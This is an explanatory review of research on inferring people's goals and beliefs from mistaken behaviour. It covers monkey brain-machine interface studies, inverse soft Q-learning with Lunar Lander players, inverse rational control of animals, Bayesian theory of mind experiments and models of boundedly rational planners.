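| Data from people | None | Scans ordered for 1,626 patients | None |

A structured model needs far less data because it rules out most explanations in advance. Its estimates are also easier to use. If the model estimates that a person is forgetful, an assistant can offer reminders, whereas a set of network weights would first have to be interpreted. But a structured model can find only the errors its designers thought of. If a forgetful person also overrates their chances, a model with a single memory parameter has to attribute both errors to forgetting.

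The reason to use a flexible model is that it can in principle represent errors nobody has thought of. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, however, the model worked only after they restricted it by supplying known rewards or starting it as an optimal planner. It learned noise more reliably than bias, and without known rewards it showed little sign of having learned any bias.

There is therefore a stronger case for the structured approach when a person's likely errors are well understood, although neither of the structured studies inferred an unknown reward and a bias together. A flexible model is still useful as a check, because if it predicts the person's behaviour much better than the structured model does, the structured model has probably left out one of the person's errors.

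Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. One way to try this would be to start the network from a planner with common human biases instead of a perfect one, then let the demonstrations correct it. Only the simulated policies in the first step of Algorithm 2 would need to change.

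## People who act on a wrong model of the physics

Most of the demonstrators in the last two sections were programmed to make particular mistakes. With real people and animals, researchers must infer the mistakes from behaviour. The most detailed attempts concern internal dynamics, which are the demonstrator's expectations about what each action will do. Researchers usually set a task with a known reward, then look for the dynamics under which the demonstrator's actions would make sense.

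### Monkeys controlling a cursor

Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, studied a monkey using a brain-machine interface, which turns recorded neural activity into movements of a cursor on a screen. The experimenter writes the rule that connects the neurons to the cursor, so the real dynamics are known exactly. The monkey has to learn from experience how its neural activity moves the cursor, and because it sees the cursor with a delay, it also has to predict where the cursor is now. Golub, Chase and Yu jointly estimated the monkey's internal model, its moment-by-moment predictions and the length of the delay. The internal model differed from the real rule and explained the neural signals significantly better than the real rule did.

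Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, measured how much of the control error such a mismatch could explain. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to targets using tens of neurons in the motor cortex. The real rule was linear:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ + b

Here xₜ is the cursor's position and velocity at step t, and uₜ is the activity of the recorded neurons. Each step lasts 33 milliseconds. Golub and colleagues assumed that the monkey predicts the cursor's movement with an equation of the same form but different numbers:

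x̃ₜ = Ãx̃ₜ₋₁ + B̃uₜ + b̃

A new target took 100 milliseconds to affect one monkey's neural activity and 133 milliseconds to affect the other's. To estimate where the monkey thinks the cursor is now, the method therefore starts from the position the monkey saw three or four steps ago and applies the internal equation once for each step since. It then finds the values of Ã, B̃ and b̃ for which the neural activity would move the cursor as directly as possible from that estimated position to the target.

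The monkeys hit nearly every target. On most trials the cursor went roughly straight there, but on some it took a roundabout path. When Golub and colleagues used the fitted internal models to interpret the same neural activity, on trials they had not used for fitting, the errors in direction were about 65 per cent smaller (70 per cent for one monkey and 59 for the other). The fitted models also implied that the monkeys meant to hold the cursor stiller before a target appeared, and to move it faster afterwards, than the real rule allowed. The researchers had assumed nothing about speed when fitting the models, so this result gives the models some independent support.

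When Golub and colleagues fitted the monkey's internal model to the cursor's movements instead of the neural activity, the model no longer explained the errors. Two patterns of neural activity can move the cursor identically under the real rule but differently under the rule the monkey assumes. The errors therefore followed a pattern in the recorded neural activity but not in the cursor's movements. Someone watching only the cursor would have had good reason to call them noise, and most studies of reward inference record only behaviour.

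eLife's reviewers of *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* proposed other explanations. One was that the monkeys might know the rule but be unable to produce some of the patterns of neural activity it requires. Golub and colleagues replied that the monkeys could move the cursor in practically every direction, with gaps typically smaller than a quarter of a degree. Another was that noise might be correlated across neurons in a way that happened to favour the fitted model. To test this, Golub and colleagues simulated a monkey with correct beliefs and realistic noise. The simulated activity fitted the real rule better than it fitted the internal model, the opposite of the result from the real monkeys.

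In 36 experiments with one monkey, the researchers also changed the rule partway through, rotating the direction in which some neurons pushed the cursor. The fitted internal model gradually moved towards the new rule, then back when the original rule returned. We would expect this if the model reflects something the monkey learns, but part of the shift follows from the monkey's improvement alone. The method fits a rule under which the neural activity would push the cursor towards the target, so as the monkey's aim improves under the real rule, the fitted rule has to come closer to it.

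### Working backwards from actions to beliefs

The method in Reddy, Dragan and Levine's 2018 study needs only a record of the person's actions. A record of what happened after each action would not help, because it reflects the real dynamics instead of what the person expected. The method uses the soft Bellman equations from the first section, which connect the reward, the dynamics and the policy. It holds the reward fixed and solves for the dynamics the person expected, which is the reverse of ordinary reward inference.

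For the commuter, a single line of algebra is enough. Suppose the commuter cares only about time, β is 0.1, and the observer sees the commuter head for the stop on 57 per cent of mornings. If the commuter believes that a bus is waiting with probability q, the stop seems to save 15q minutes, so

0.1 × 15q = log(0.57 / 0.43)

and q ≈ 0.19. The commuter expects a bus on about one morning in five, when one is really there on four. The observer needs to know both the reward and β to draw this conclusion. A commuter with correct beliefs who valued the walk at about nine minutes would make the same choices, and so would one with correct beliefs, no liking for walking and a β of 0.023.

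In a larger task, each belief affects the values of many states, so the observer needs an algorithm. Reddy and colleagues call theirs inverse soft Q-learning. The observer watches the person do several tasks, each with a known reward Rᵢ. Each task i has its own action values Qᵢ, but all the tasks share internal dynamics T. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann model turns the action values into the probability of each action, πᵢ(a|s).

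If the algorithm only had to make the observed actions likely, it could choose any convenient Q values and would learn nothing about T. It therefore also has to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The amount by which it fails to do so is the Bellman error:

δᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) (Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′))

where Vᵢ is the soft value of each state, calculated from Qᵢ. If δᵢ is zero for every state and action, the Q values are exactly those that someone with beliefs T and reward Rᵢ would reach by planning. The ideal solution makes the observed actions as likely as possible while keeping every δᵢ at zero. In practice, the algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty and minimises

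−Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σ δᵢ(s,a)²

The objective sums the log probabilities over the observed actions and the squared Bellman errors over all states and actions, including those the person never tried. The number ρ sets the weight on the squared errors. Gradient descent adjusts the Q values and the beliefs at the same time, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve the planning problem again for each set of beliefs it tries. But the final Q values then satisfy the Bellman equation only approximately.

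In a continuous world such as a video game, the algorithm can't check every state. Reddy and colleagues check a sample of states, which they collect by running a random policy. They also assume that the person expects a single, certain outcome from each action.

### Why one task is not enough

Even when the reward is known, watching someone do one task is usually not enough to determine their beliefs. Suppose someone in the middle of a grid wants to reach a target above and to the right, and presses the left key. They may think the key moves them up, moves them right, or takes them straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues point out that an algorithm given only one task can choose the last kind of explanation, in which the person always expects the best possible outcome.

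Observing the person on more tasks rules out most of these explanations. If the target moves to the bottom left and the person, in the same square, now presses a different key, they can't believe that the left key always leads to the target. This reasoning assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same from task to task, which Reddy and colleagues consider reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it unintuitive.

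They also restrict which beliefs the algorithm may consider, with what they call an action-intent prior:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ_b T_real(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a)

Here f(b|s,a) is the probability that someone who takes action a in state s intends the effect that action b really has. The person can be wrong about which key does what, but not about which moves are possible, so they never expect to jump across the grid. For a seven-by-seven grid with four keys, an unrestricted table of beliefs has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 entries, while a table of intentions has 49 × 4 × 4 = 784.

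The restriction can also cause the wrong belief to be inferred. The commuter is wrong about how often the bus comes, but the action-intent prior allows only beliefs that mix the real effects of heading for the stop and of walking from home. The inferred belief would be that about three in four attempts to reach the stop turn into a walk to the office. This fits the observed mornings perfectly, but an assistant that relied on it would offer directions to the stop instead of a timetable.

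### Tests with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users with scrambled controls in a seven-by-seven grid. One user had the same wrong idea about the keys everywhere, such as thinking that "down" was "left", while the other had different wrong ideas in different squares. There were 49 possible tasks, one for each target square, and the algorithm received 1,000 demonstrations of each task it trained on.

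The learned beliefs became more accurate with more tasks, and were much easier to learn when the scrambling was the same on every square. The action-intent prior also helped in that case, but its effect was inconsistent when the scrambling varied from square to square.

Another simulated user had to move an object to a target using the arrow keys. The keys controlled the object's acceleration, but the user thought they controlled its velocity and expected it to stop as soon as the key was released. So the object swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm correctly learned that the user expected no inertia and thought the keys set the velocity.

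The test most relevant to reward inference used the grid and the user with the same scrambling everywhere. The observer had to infer an unknown reward and was scored on how much true reward a policy based on the inferred reward would earn. Standard inference, which assumed that the user knew the controls, failed. A second method, which learned the user's internal dynamics from tasks with known rewards and then used them to infer the unknown reward, was accurate. A third, which estimated the reward and the internal dynamics together, did better than chance but much worse than the second.

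The joint method was a variant of one that Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. Their equations have separate terms for the real dynamics and the dynamics the demonstrator believes in, but their experiments set the two equal because the aim was to learn from fewer demonstrations. A simulated traveller crossed a map made from satellite images, where a move succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground but only 30 per cent in forest. A long detour round the forest suggests that it is hard to cross, even to an observer who has never seen anyone try. Their method used such evidence to estimate both the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy more accurately than methods that learned the dynamics only from observed moves, especially with few demonstrations.

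Their method benefits from being able to learn the dynamics from both the traveller's choices and what happens next. If the traveller may have false beliefs, what happens next is no direct evidence of those beliefs, so an observer has to infer both the beliefs and the reward from the choices alone. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that without some further constraint, an observer can't tell a high reward from overly optimistic beliefs about the dynamics. Reddy and colleagues' algorithm can in principle run without known rewards, but they found that it then usually failed to learn the right dynamics. Its advantage over joint estimation therefore probably comes mostly from the tasks with known rewards.

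### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

To find out whether real people err in this way, Reddy and colleagues had 12 participants play Lunar Lander, in which the player steers with a main engine and two side thrusters. The flags marking the landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with known goals. After 9 to 18 practice attempts, each person played 45 times with assistance and 45 times without. Some began with assistance and others without, so that practice would not favour either condition.

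Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, set the physics of the game. Reddy and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of these numbers as candidates for what the players believed. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, so they then varied it alone. The players' actions made the most sense in a game slower than the real one. Slower motion also means weaker forces, which fits the impression that players underestimated gravity. The 10 players whom Hong and colleagues recorded also underestimated it.

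The assistant used this slower game to interpret each key press. If the player chose action a_h in state s, the assistant carried out the action a that minimised

D(T(s′|s,a_h) ‖ T_real(s′|s,a))

It worked out where the player expected to go next, then took the action that would come closest to getting there. It did not need the locations of the flags.

With assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

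| Measure | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The assistance did not make the game easy. Even with it, the average player disagreed slightly with the statement that they hadn't crashed.

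### Whether the study recovered the players' beliefs

Nobody can directly compare the learned dynamics with what a person believes, but Reddy and colleagues wrote that the success of the assistance gave them confidence in those dynamics. The ratings offer some support. Agreement that intended actions were carried out rose by 2.5 points, while agreement that actions were carried out rose by 0.67, which was not statistically significant. We would expect this difference if the assistant was replacing the actions players entered with the ones they intended.

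But assistance based on a slower game might help beginners land more often even if their beliefs about the physics were correct, because it made the spacecraft respond more gently and reduced its average speed by 30 per cent. The study compared this assistance only with no assistance. A better test would also include an assistant that slowed the craft by the same amount without estimating the player's beliefs.

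Slow reactions could also produce the same estimate. A player who knows the physics perfectly but responds a fifth of a second late will fire the engine too late, just like a player who thinks the game is slower than it is. Golub and colleagues included a delay in their model of the monkeys, but Reddy and colleagues' model has none. It could adjust only the game's settings, so it had to represent any slowness in the player as a belief about the game.

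Players acted about once every three seconds without assistance and more often with it. The increase may have come from the craft now doing what they expected, or from their now having time to act, so the number of actions per minute isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Reddy and colleagues trained each player's assistant on the unassisted play of earlier participants. They then fitted a model to that player's own unassisted attempts, and found the same internal dynamics each time. The 12 players may all have shared one false belief, but slow reactions and the difficulty of the game could also explain why the results matched.

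The paper suggests that people may instead know the real dynamics but be unable to plan with them. Working out where a spinning, falling craft will be in three seconds takes a lot of calculation, so players may plan with a simpler model that they don't believe. Their actions would then look exactly like those of someone who believed the simple model.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations directly by pausing the game and asking players where the craft will be a second later. Slow reactions should not affect the answers. Players with a false belief should answer wrongly however long they have to think, while players who use a simplified model only to save effort should do better with more time. These questions would be the equivalent of the survey questions that Manski proposed for economics.

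The assistant may not need to know whether the player believes the slower physics or only plans with it, because in either case it can infer from a key press where the player is trying to go. An observer inferring an unknown reward could also use the estimated dynamics in either case, provided that the person made the same errors in the new task. The cause of the errors matters when conditions change. Explaining the physics might correct a false belief but would not speed up slow reactions, and someone with plenty of time might stop using the simplified model. An observer who kept correcting for an error that had disappeared would then start to misread what the person wants.

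Reddy and colleagues also did not infer what any participant wanted. They told the players the goal, and tested reward inference only on the simulated user with scrambled keys. The experiment with people is good evidence that they make systematic errors consistent with believing the game is slower than it is. It is weaker evidence that they hold this belief, and it doesn't test whether correcting for the errors leads to the right reward.

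### Inferring beliefs and costs together

Neuroscientists have developed a similar approach called inverse rational control. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) calls an agent rational if it acts optimally according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong and the agent performs badly as a result. The method aims to find the beliefs and preferences that would make the observed behaviour rational.

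Their main example is a navigation task for laboratory animals. A target called a firefly flashes briefly on a virtual plain, and the animal has to steer to that spot and stop. The plain has no landmarks, so the animal has to use its own steering and the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far it has travelled. It receives a reward only if it stops close enough to the target. *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* describes a version that macaques and people performed with a joystick.

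The method has three steps:

1. Define a family of possible tasks, which differ in such things as how far each movement command carries the animal, how unpredictable its motion is and how much effort costs.
2. Train a neural network to act well in all of these tasks, giving it the numbers that define each task as an input. This produces a whole range of simulated animals, each of which is rational for its own version of the task.
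3. Search for the numbers whose simulated animal would be most likely to behave as the real one did.

The most expensive part, learning to plan, happens only once. The third step also has to estimate what the animal believed at each moment. In a simple version of the task, the agent moves along a line without seeing anything after the flash. Its belief about its position relative to the target has a mean μ and a variance σ², which change at each step:

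μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ga

σ²ₜ₊₁ = σ²ₜ + σ₀²

Here a is the chosen movement, g is how far the agent thinks each movement takes it, and σ₀² is the uncertainty it thinks each step adds. Daptardar and colleagues recovered g and σ₀ for simulated agents, almost always within the margin of error set by the amount of data. They did the same for a two-dimensional version with three unknown numbers, and their estimates of the agents' changing beliefs closely matched the true ones.

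Daptardar and colleagues estimated only parameters of the dynamics in these experiments, although their method also allows for unknown rewards. The earlier *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) recovered both the internal model and the reward function, for simulated agents searching for food. Daptardar and colleagues accept that recovering both is not possible in general and requires a sufficiently constrained model.

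In the firefly task, varying the distance to the target can separate some false beliefs from some costs. Suppose an animal consistently stops too early. If it thinks each movement takes it 25 per cent further than it does, it will cover 80 per cent of the distance to every target, stopping after 4 metres when the target is 5 metres away and after 8 when it is 10 metres away. An animal that judged distance correctly but disliked effort would have little reason to stop well short, since that earns nothing. It would travel to near targets and ignore distant ones. But varying the distance can't separate the false belief from a tendency to remember every target as 20 per cent closer than it was, because both lead to the same stopping points.

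Chen (2022), in *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reported the first use of inverse rational control on experimental data. The analysis infers, among other things, where a monkey thinks it is, how uncertain it is, how noisy it assumes its senses are, and how it weighs rewards against the cost of acting. Nobody knows the true values for a monkey, so the main reason to trust the estimates is that the method gave accurate results for simulated agents. Those agents were built from the same family of models that the method searches. Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to real data would not show that an animal also belongs to that family.

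*Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* uses a related method to estimate both costs and beliefs from how people follow a moving target on a screen with a mouse. People whose cursor lags behind may not see the target clearly, may be avoiding the effort of moving the mouse, or may have the wrong idea of how the target moves. An observer who assumed their beliefs were correct would have to attribute the whole lag to eyesight and effort. The method estimates all three factors, along with the variability of people's movements, from simulated and previously published human data.

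### Checks against instructions, and errors that differ between people

A direct way to check a method for inferring goals is to tell people which goal to pursue and see whether the method identifies it. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* does this for a task that people can complete with either of two control objectives. The researchers first simulated both objectives to see how the movements would differ, then used those differences to identify which objective each human participant had been told to use. After this check, they applied the method to monkeys, which can't follow such instructions.

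This gives the researchers a true answer to compare with the estimate, which Reddy and colleagues lacked. But it covers only two objectives and tests goals, not beliefs. To test beliefs in a similar way, researchers could teach different groups different physics and see whether the method can tell the groups apart. Golub and colleagues came closest when they changed the rule connecting the monkey's neurons to the cursor.

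Pooling data from different people can also hide systematic errors. *Uncovering persistent biases in human path integration*, a 2026 study of people keeping track of their position in virtual reality, finds that individuals have their own left or right biases. Earlier experiments found such biases in blindfolded people walking in the real world. If an observer fits one model to people who veer left and people who veer right, the errors may largely cancel, and what remains will look like noise. Reddy and colleagues avoided this by also fitting a model to each player.

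Other recent studies attribute changes in behaviour to changing rewards or costs. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that people reaching for something seem to avoid sudden acceleration and sudden changes in the turning forces at their joints. A model that let the weights on these costs change during the reach reproduced the recorded movements much more accurately than models with fixed weights. But this flexibility makes it easier to mistake a belief for a preference. If someone misjudges how heavy their arm will feel halfway through a reach, the model can fit the resulting movement by changing the weights at that point.

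The same ambiguity arises when animals are learning. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred how the internal rewards of mice changed as they learned a labyrinth, and predicted actions left out of the fitting. But a mouse learning where the passages lead will change its route even if its goals stay the same. A model that can adjust only the rewards would attribute the new route to a change in what the mouse wants.

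## How people explain the mistakes of others

Suppose Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday morning and finds the door locked. Most people would say he wanted a book and thought the library was open. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use Harold to show how much such explanations depend on context. If he turns up at midnight on a Saturday, he may have expected the library to be closed but needed a book badly enough to try. If he is carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he has probably come to use the night drop box.

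People make these judgements quickly and often agree, so researchers use human judges as a benchmark for reward inference. Because researchers can rarely check what a demonstrator wanted, they check whether an algorithm reaches the same conclusion as people who saw the same behaviour.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain people's behaviour by what they think and want. Bayesian theory of mind models this ability as Bayesian reward inference that also estimates the demonstrator's beliefs.

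To test the idea, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, which has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck, which never appears in the animation.

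A little algebra shows how belief and desire trade off. Suppose the walk to the hidden spot costs c points, the walk back costs another c, and the student values the Mexican truck D points more than the Korean one. If the student thinks the Mexican truck is there with probability p, and would otherwise come back, it is worth going to look when

p > 2c / (D + c)

With c = 10, a student who prefers Mexican food by 30 points must think the truck is more likely than not to be there. With a 90-point preference, a belief of just over 20 per cent is enough. Either student could therefore make the same walk, but a longer walk would require a stronger belief, a stronger preference or both. The judges' ratings also changed with the length of the walk, in the direction the model predicted.

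The modelled student updates beliefs correctly on seeing a parking spot, loses a point for every step, and makes Boltzmann choices based on those beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared this model with three simpler ones. They used ratings of 73 scenarios from 16 judges, apparently the same people as in 2011. The table gives each model's correlation with the judges' average ratings.

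| Model | Ratings of what the student liked | Ratings of what the student had expected |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement towards each truck, with no beliefs or desires | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model in which the student knows everything makes the same assumption that misled the observer of the shoppers with the old notice. It matches the judges' ratings of desires less well than the full model does, and it fails completely to match their ratings of beliefs. But two results make this comparison less decisive. Simple movement cues matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did, although they needed ten fitted weights. The 73 scenarios also fell into seven basic types, and within a type the full model's predictions had almost no correlation with the desire ratings (0.07).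 The figure of 0.91 therefore reflects the full model's success at distinguishing the seven types rather than the individual scenarios.

The experiment also included five animations in which the student took a needlessly long way round the building. No combination of belief and desire could make this route rational. These animations accounted for most of the model's largest errors in the 2011 analysis, and the 2017 analysis left them out. The model can explain a walk based on a false belief, but it can account for a bad plan only as Boltzmann noise.

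A second experiment, with 176 people, reversed the problem. The judges knew which food the student preferred, but not where the food carts were or which were open, and had to infer the locations from the student's route. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model in which the student knows everything. People can evidently use a known goal to infer what someone must have seen, much as researchers use known-reward tasks to infer what someone believes.

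### One route with several explanations

Evans and colleagues added planning biases to this approach. They describe an agent by five things, which the observer infers together:

θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, β)

- p(s) is what the agent initially believes about the world, such as which restaurants are open.
- U is the utility function, which plays the role of the reward.
- Y is the agent's type: one that doesn't discount the future, a naive discounter or a sophisticated one.
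- k is the discount rate. The agent divides a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd.
- β is the inverse temperature, as in the Boltzmann model. (Evans and colleagues write it as α.)

As in Shah and colleagues' simulations, only the sophisticated agent foresees its own temptations. At each real decision, d resets to zero, so rewards become more tempting as the agent approaches them. A naive agent, however, plans as if its future choices will use today's discounts.

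For example, suppose k is 1, doughnuts are worth 10 points and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 19. One doughnut shop is 4 steps from the start. The café is 7 steps away by a route that passes a second doughnut shop, and 8 steps away by a route that avoids it. At the start, the café is worth 19/8 ≈ 2.4 and the nearest doughnuts are worth 10/5 = 2, so the naive agent sets out for the café by the shorter route. After four steps, the second doughnut shop is 1 step away and the café is 3. The doughnuts are now worth 10/2 = 5 and the café 19/4 = 4.75, so the naive agent goes into the doughnut shop. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the longer route, which is worth 19/9 ≈ 2.1 at the start, slightly more than the nearest doughnuts.

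An observer who sees only the longer route could explain it in other ways. In one version of the task, the agent also passes a closed noodle shop. The explanations lead to different conclusions about what the agent wants and how to help it.

| Why the agent took the longer route | What the agent wants | What an assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid the temptation of doughnuts | The café | Suggest routes without doughnut shops |
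| Thought the noodle shop was open | Noodles | Provide opening hours |
| Likes a long walk | The walk as well as the meal | Leave the route alone |
| Chose badly by chance | Probably the café | Suggest the shorter route |

Suggesting the shorter route would help an agent that had made a random error but lead the sophisticated agent to the doughnuts.

The inference method tries a grid of values for all five parts of θ and calculates how likely each combination would make the observed route. The result shows which explanations depend on each other. If the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, it must like noodles a lot, because otherwise it would not have gone that way. Without that belief, the route is no evidence of how much it likes noodles.

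Temptation can explain the longer route only within a narrow range of values. In the example above, with little noise, the sophisticated agent takes that route only if the café is worth between 18 and 20 points. Below 18, it goes to the nearest doughnut shop, and above 20, it can safely walk past the other shop. Bayesian inference penalises explanations that need such precise values, so it gives temptation less weight unless the observer has other evidence for it.

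### What the judges inferred

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people reason in this way. In one, 120 people saw either the route that ends at the second doughnut shop or the longer route to the café. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen it make two trips that suggested it preferred the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. People who saw the doughnut route gave the highest ratings to the explanation that the agent had given in to temptation, and people who saw the longer route favored the explanation that it was avoiding temptation. Explanations such as wanting variety or liking doughnuts received lower ratings.

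In another experiment, the judges had not seen any earlier trips and did not know whether the agent was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 people for the doughnut route and 40 for the longer one. False beliefs (for example, the agent didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop) and plain preferences (the agent liked the second one better) were more common than temptation. The three kinds of explanation that the model scored highest were also the three that people gave most often.

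These two experiments are good evidence that people consider explanations other than preference and random error. Background information also easily changed the judges' explanations. Without information about the agent's knowledge and earlier trips, they more often explained similar routes by beliefs or tastes than by temptation.

The remaining experiment tested whether such explanations affect the preference people infer. Fifty judges saw three trips by the same agent, two to the doughnut shop and one to the café by the longer route, and had to say which place the agent preferred. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 27 of the 50 judges (54 per cent) chose the café.

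This is close to an even split, though Evans and colleagues describe it as a majority who, like the model, inferred a preference for the café. They give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is about one standard error, so a 95 per cent interval for the share of all such judges would run from about 40 to 68 per cent. If every judge had tossed a coin, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least 27 picked the café.

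The result shows that more than a few people don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one. It doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the café despite the doughnuts, or that the judges reasoned like the model instead of guessing. The match between 54 and 59 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of confidence. If every judge had been 59 per cent sure of the café and had picked the likelier answer, all 50 would have chosen it. The model's figure also depends partly on its prior, and rises if the observer starts out thinking that high noise is less likely.

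### People who plan only part of the way

Harold could have avoided his wasted trip by checking the opening hours. Other mistakes happen because people start acting before they have finished planning. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that repeats these steps:

1. If the current plan covers the present situation, follow it.
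2. Otherwise, draw a random budget for how many states to consider.
3. Search forward from the present, usually examining the most promising states first.
4. When the budget runs out, adopt the plan that leads to the last state examined, even if it stops short of the goal.

The third step uses an exponential rule like the Boltzmann model's:

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s,g)/γ)

Here f(s,g) is the cost of reaching state s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ controls how random the search is. The randomness affects what the agent thinks about, and the agent carries out the resulting plan without further errors. One poor plan can therefore lead to a series of poor actions, which the Boltzmann model would have to treat as separate errors.

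The main test uses a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and then disappears, so an agent that uses its keys carelessly can lock itself out for good. Eight people watched ten recorded paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the bounded-planner observer and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann observer. On one path where the agent had to turn back for a second key, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.80. After the agent turned back, the Boltzmann observer still inferred that it wanted the yellow gem, because random action noise can easily undo an earlier move.

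This was a small pilot study, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed β at 1 for the main Boltzmann observer. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison by fitting every model to the judges' answers. They also added two kinds of mistake, in which the agent confuses its goal with a similar one or occasionally carries out an action it did not plan.

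In the maze, the agent's rough estimate of distance ignores locked doors. On one path, it wants the red gem, which is behind two doors, and uses its only key on the nearer door instead of first collecting two more. As soon as it opened that door, the 18 judges recognised that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The Boltzmann observer gave the red gem a lower probability and favoured the yellow one, the only gem the agent could reach without a key. The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent has considered every consequence, so it treats opening the door as evidence that the agent does not want the red gem.

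In the other task, 27 judges watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", the judges inferred it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann observer gave a higher probability to a word like "reap" than to "pear", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

The full model's correlation with average judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than the Boltzmann model's in both cases. But the advantage depended on the type of mistake. The Boltzmann model did slightly better when the agent had only taken a few false steps in the maze. It also did well when a bad plan with the blocks took only one or two actions to undo, perhaps because such a short error looks like a slip.

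Alanqary and colleagues tried six values of β in the Boltzmann model. For the maze, the lowest value, 0.125, matched the judges best. At that setting, an action that wastes two steps is only 22 per cent less likely than the best action. For the blocks, the best match was 2, which makes an equally wasteful action about 98 per cent less likely. In the maze, where the planning mistakes were longer and sometimes irreversible, the model came closest to the judges when it was set to treat the agent as careless at every step.

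The bounded planner that best matched the judges considers an average of about 18 states each time it plans, in puzzles with roughly 100,000 states. This describes the agent the judges seem to have had in mind, but doesn't show that people plan so little.

Judges could also infer a goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about the last two paths each judge saw, the judges noticed 81 per cent of the mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent of those with the blocks. They correctly identified unintended actions only 20 per cent of the time. An assistant may need to do better, since someone who has dropped a block needs different help from someone who has misspelled a word.

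### More limits, more goals

Later studies have tried to make both the agent and the observer more realistic. Like the agents they watch, human observers have limited time and memory, and working out the best plan for every possible goal takes a lot of both. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) therefore limits the observer's planning as well. Its model matched people's judgements better than a model with full planning did, and the advantage grew as the tasks became more complex. People also differed in how limited their reasoning seemed to be.

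*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) includes goals that cannot be achieved. Its observer treats a goal's achievability as part of the prior, and the agent's actions and their timing as evidence. This distinction matters in the maze, where judges attributed a goal to an agent that had just made that goal impossible.

Some of this work still uses the Boltzmann model. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), which lets the observer think of new goals as it watches, combines limited planning with Boltzmann choices between actions. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) also uses Boltzmann choices, but calculates the cost of each action from the state the agent believes it is in. In both papers, noise accounts only for behavior that limited planning or a false belief does not explain.

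Other work aims to avoid building a new model by hand for every task. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, describe a system that builds the model automatically, then uses it to infer the agent's mental state. The system matched human judgements better than the others they tested. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, extends the replanning approach so that it handles hundreds of possible goals and runs faster than real time.

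Most recently, *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) asked people to infer an agent's goal from what it did to a set of blocks, or its action from the result. Its model correlated with their judgements at 0.88, significantly higher than any alternative tested. Like the earlier studies, it measures a model's success by agreement with people.

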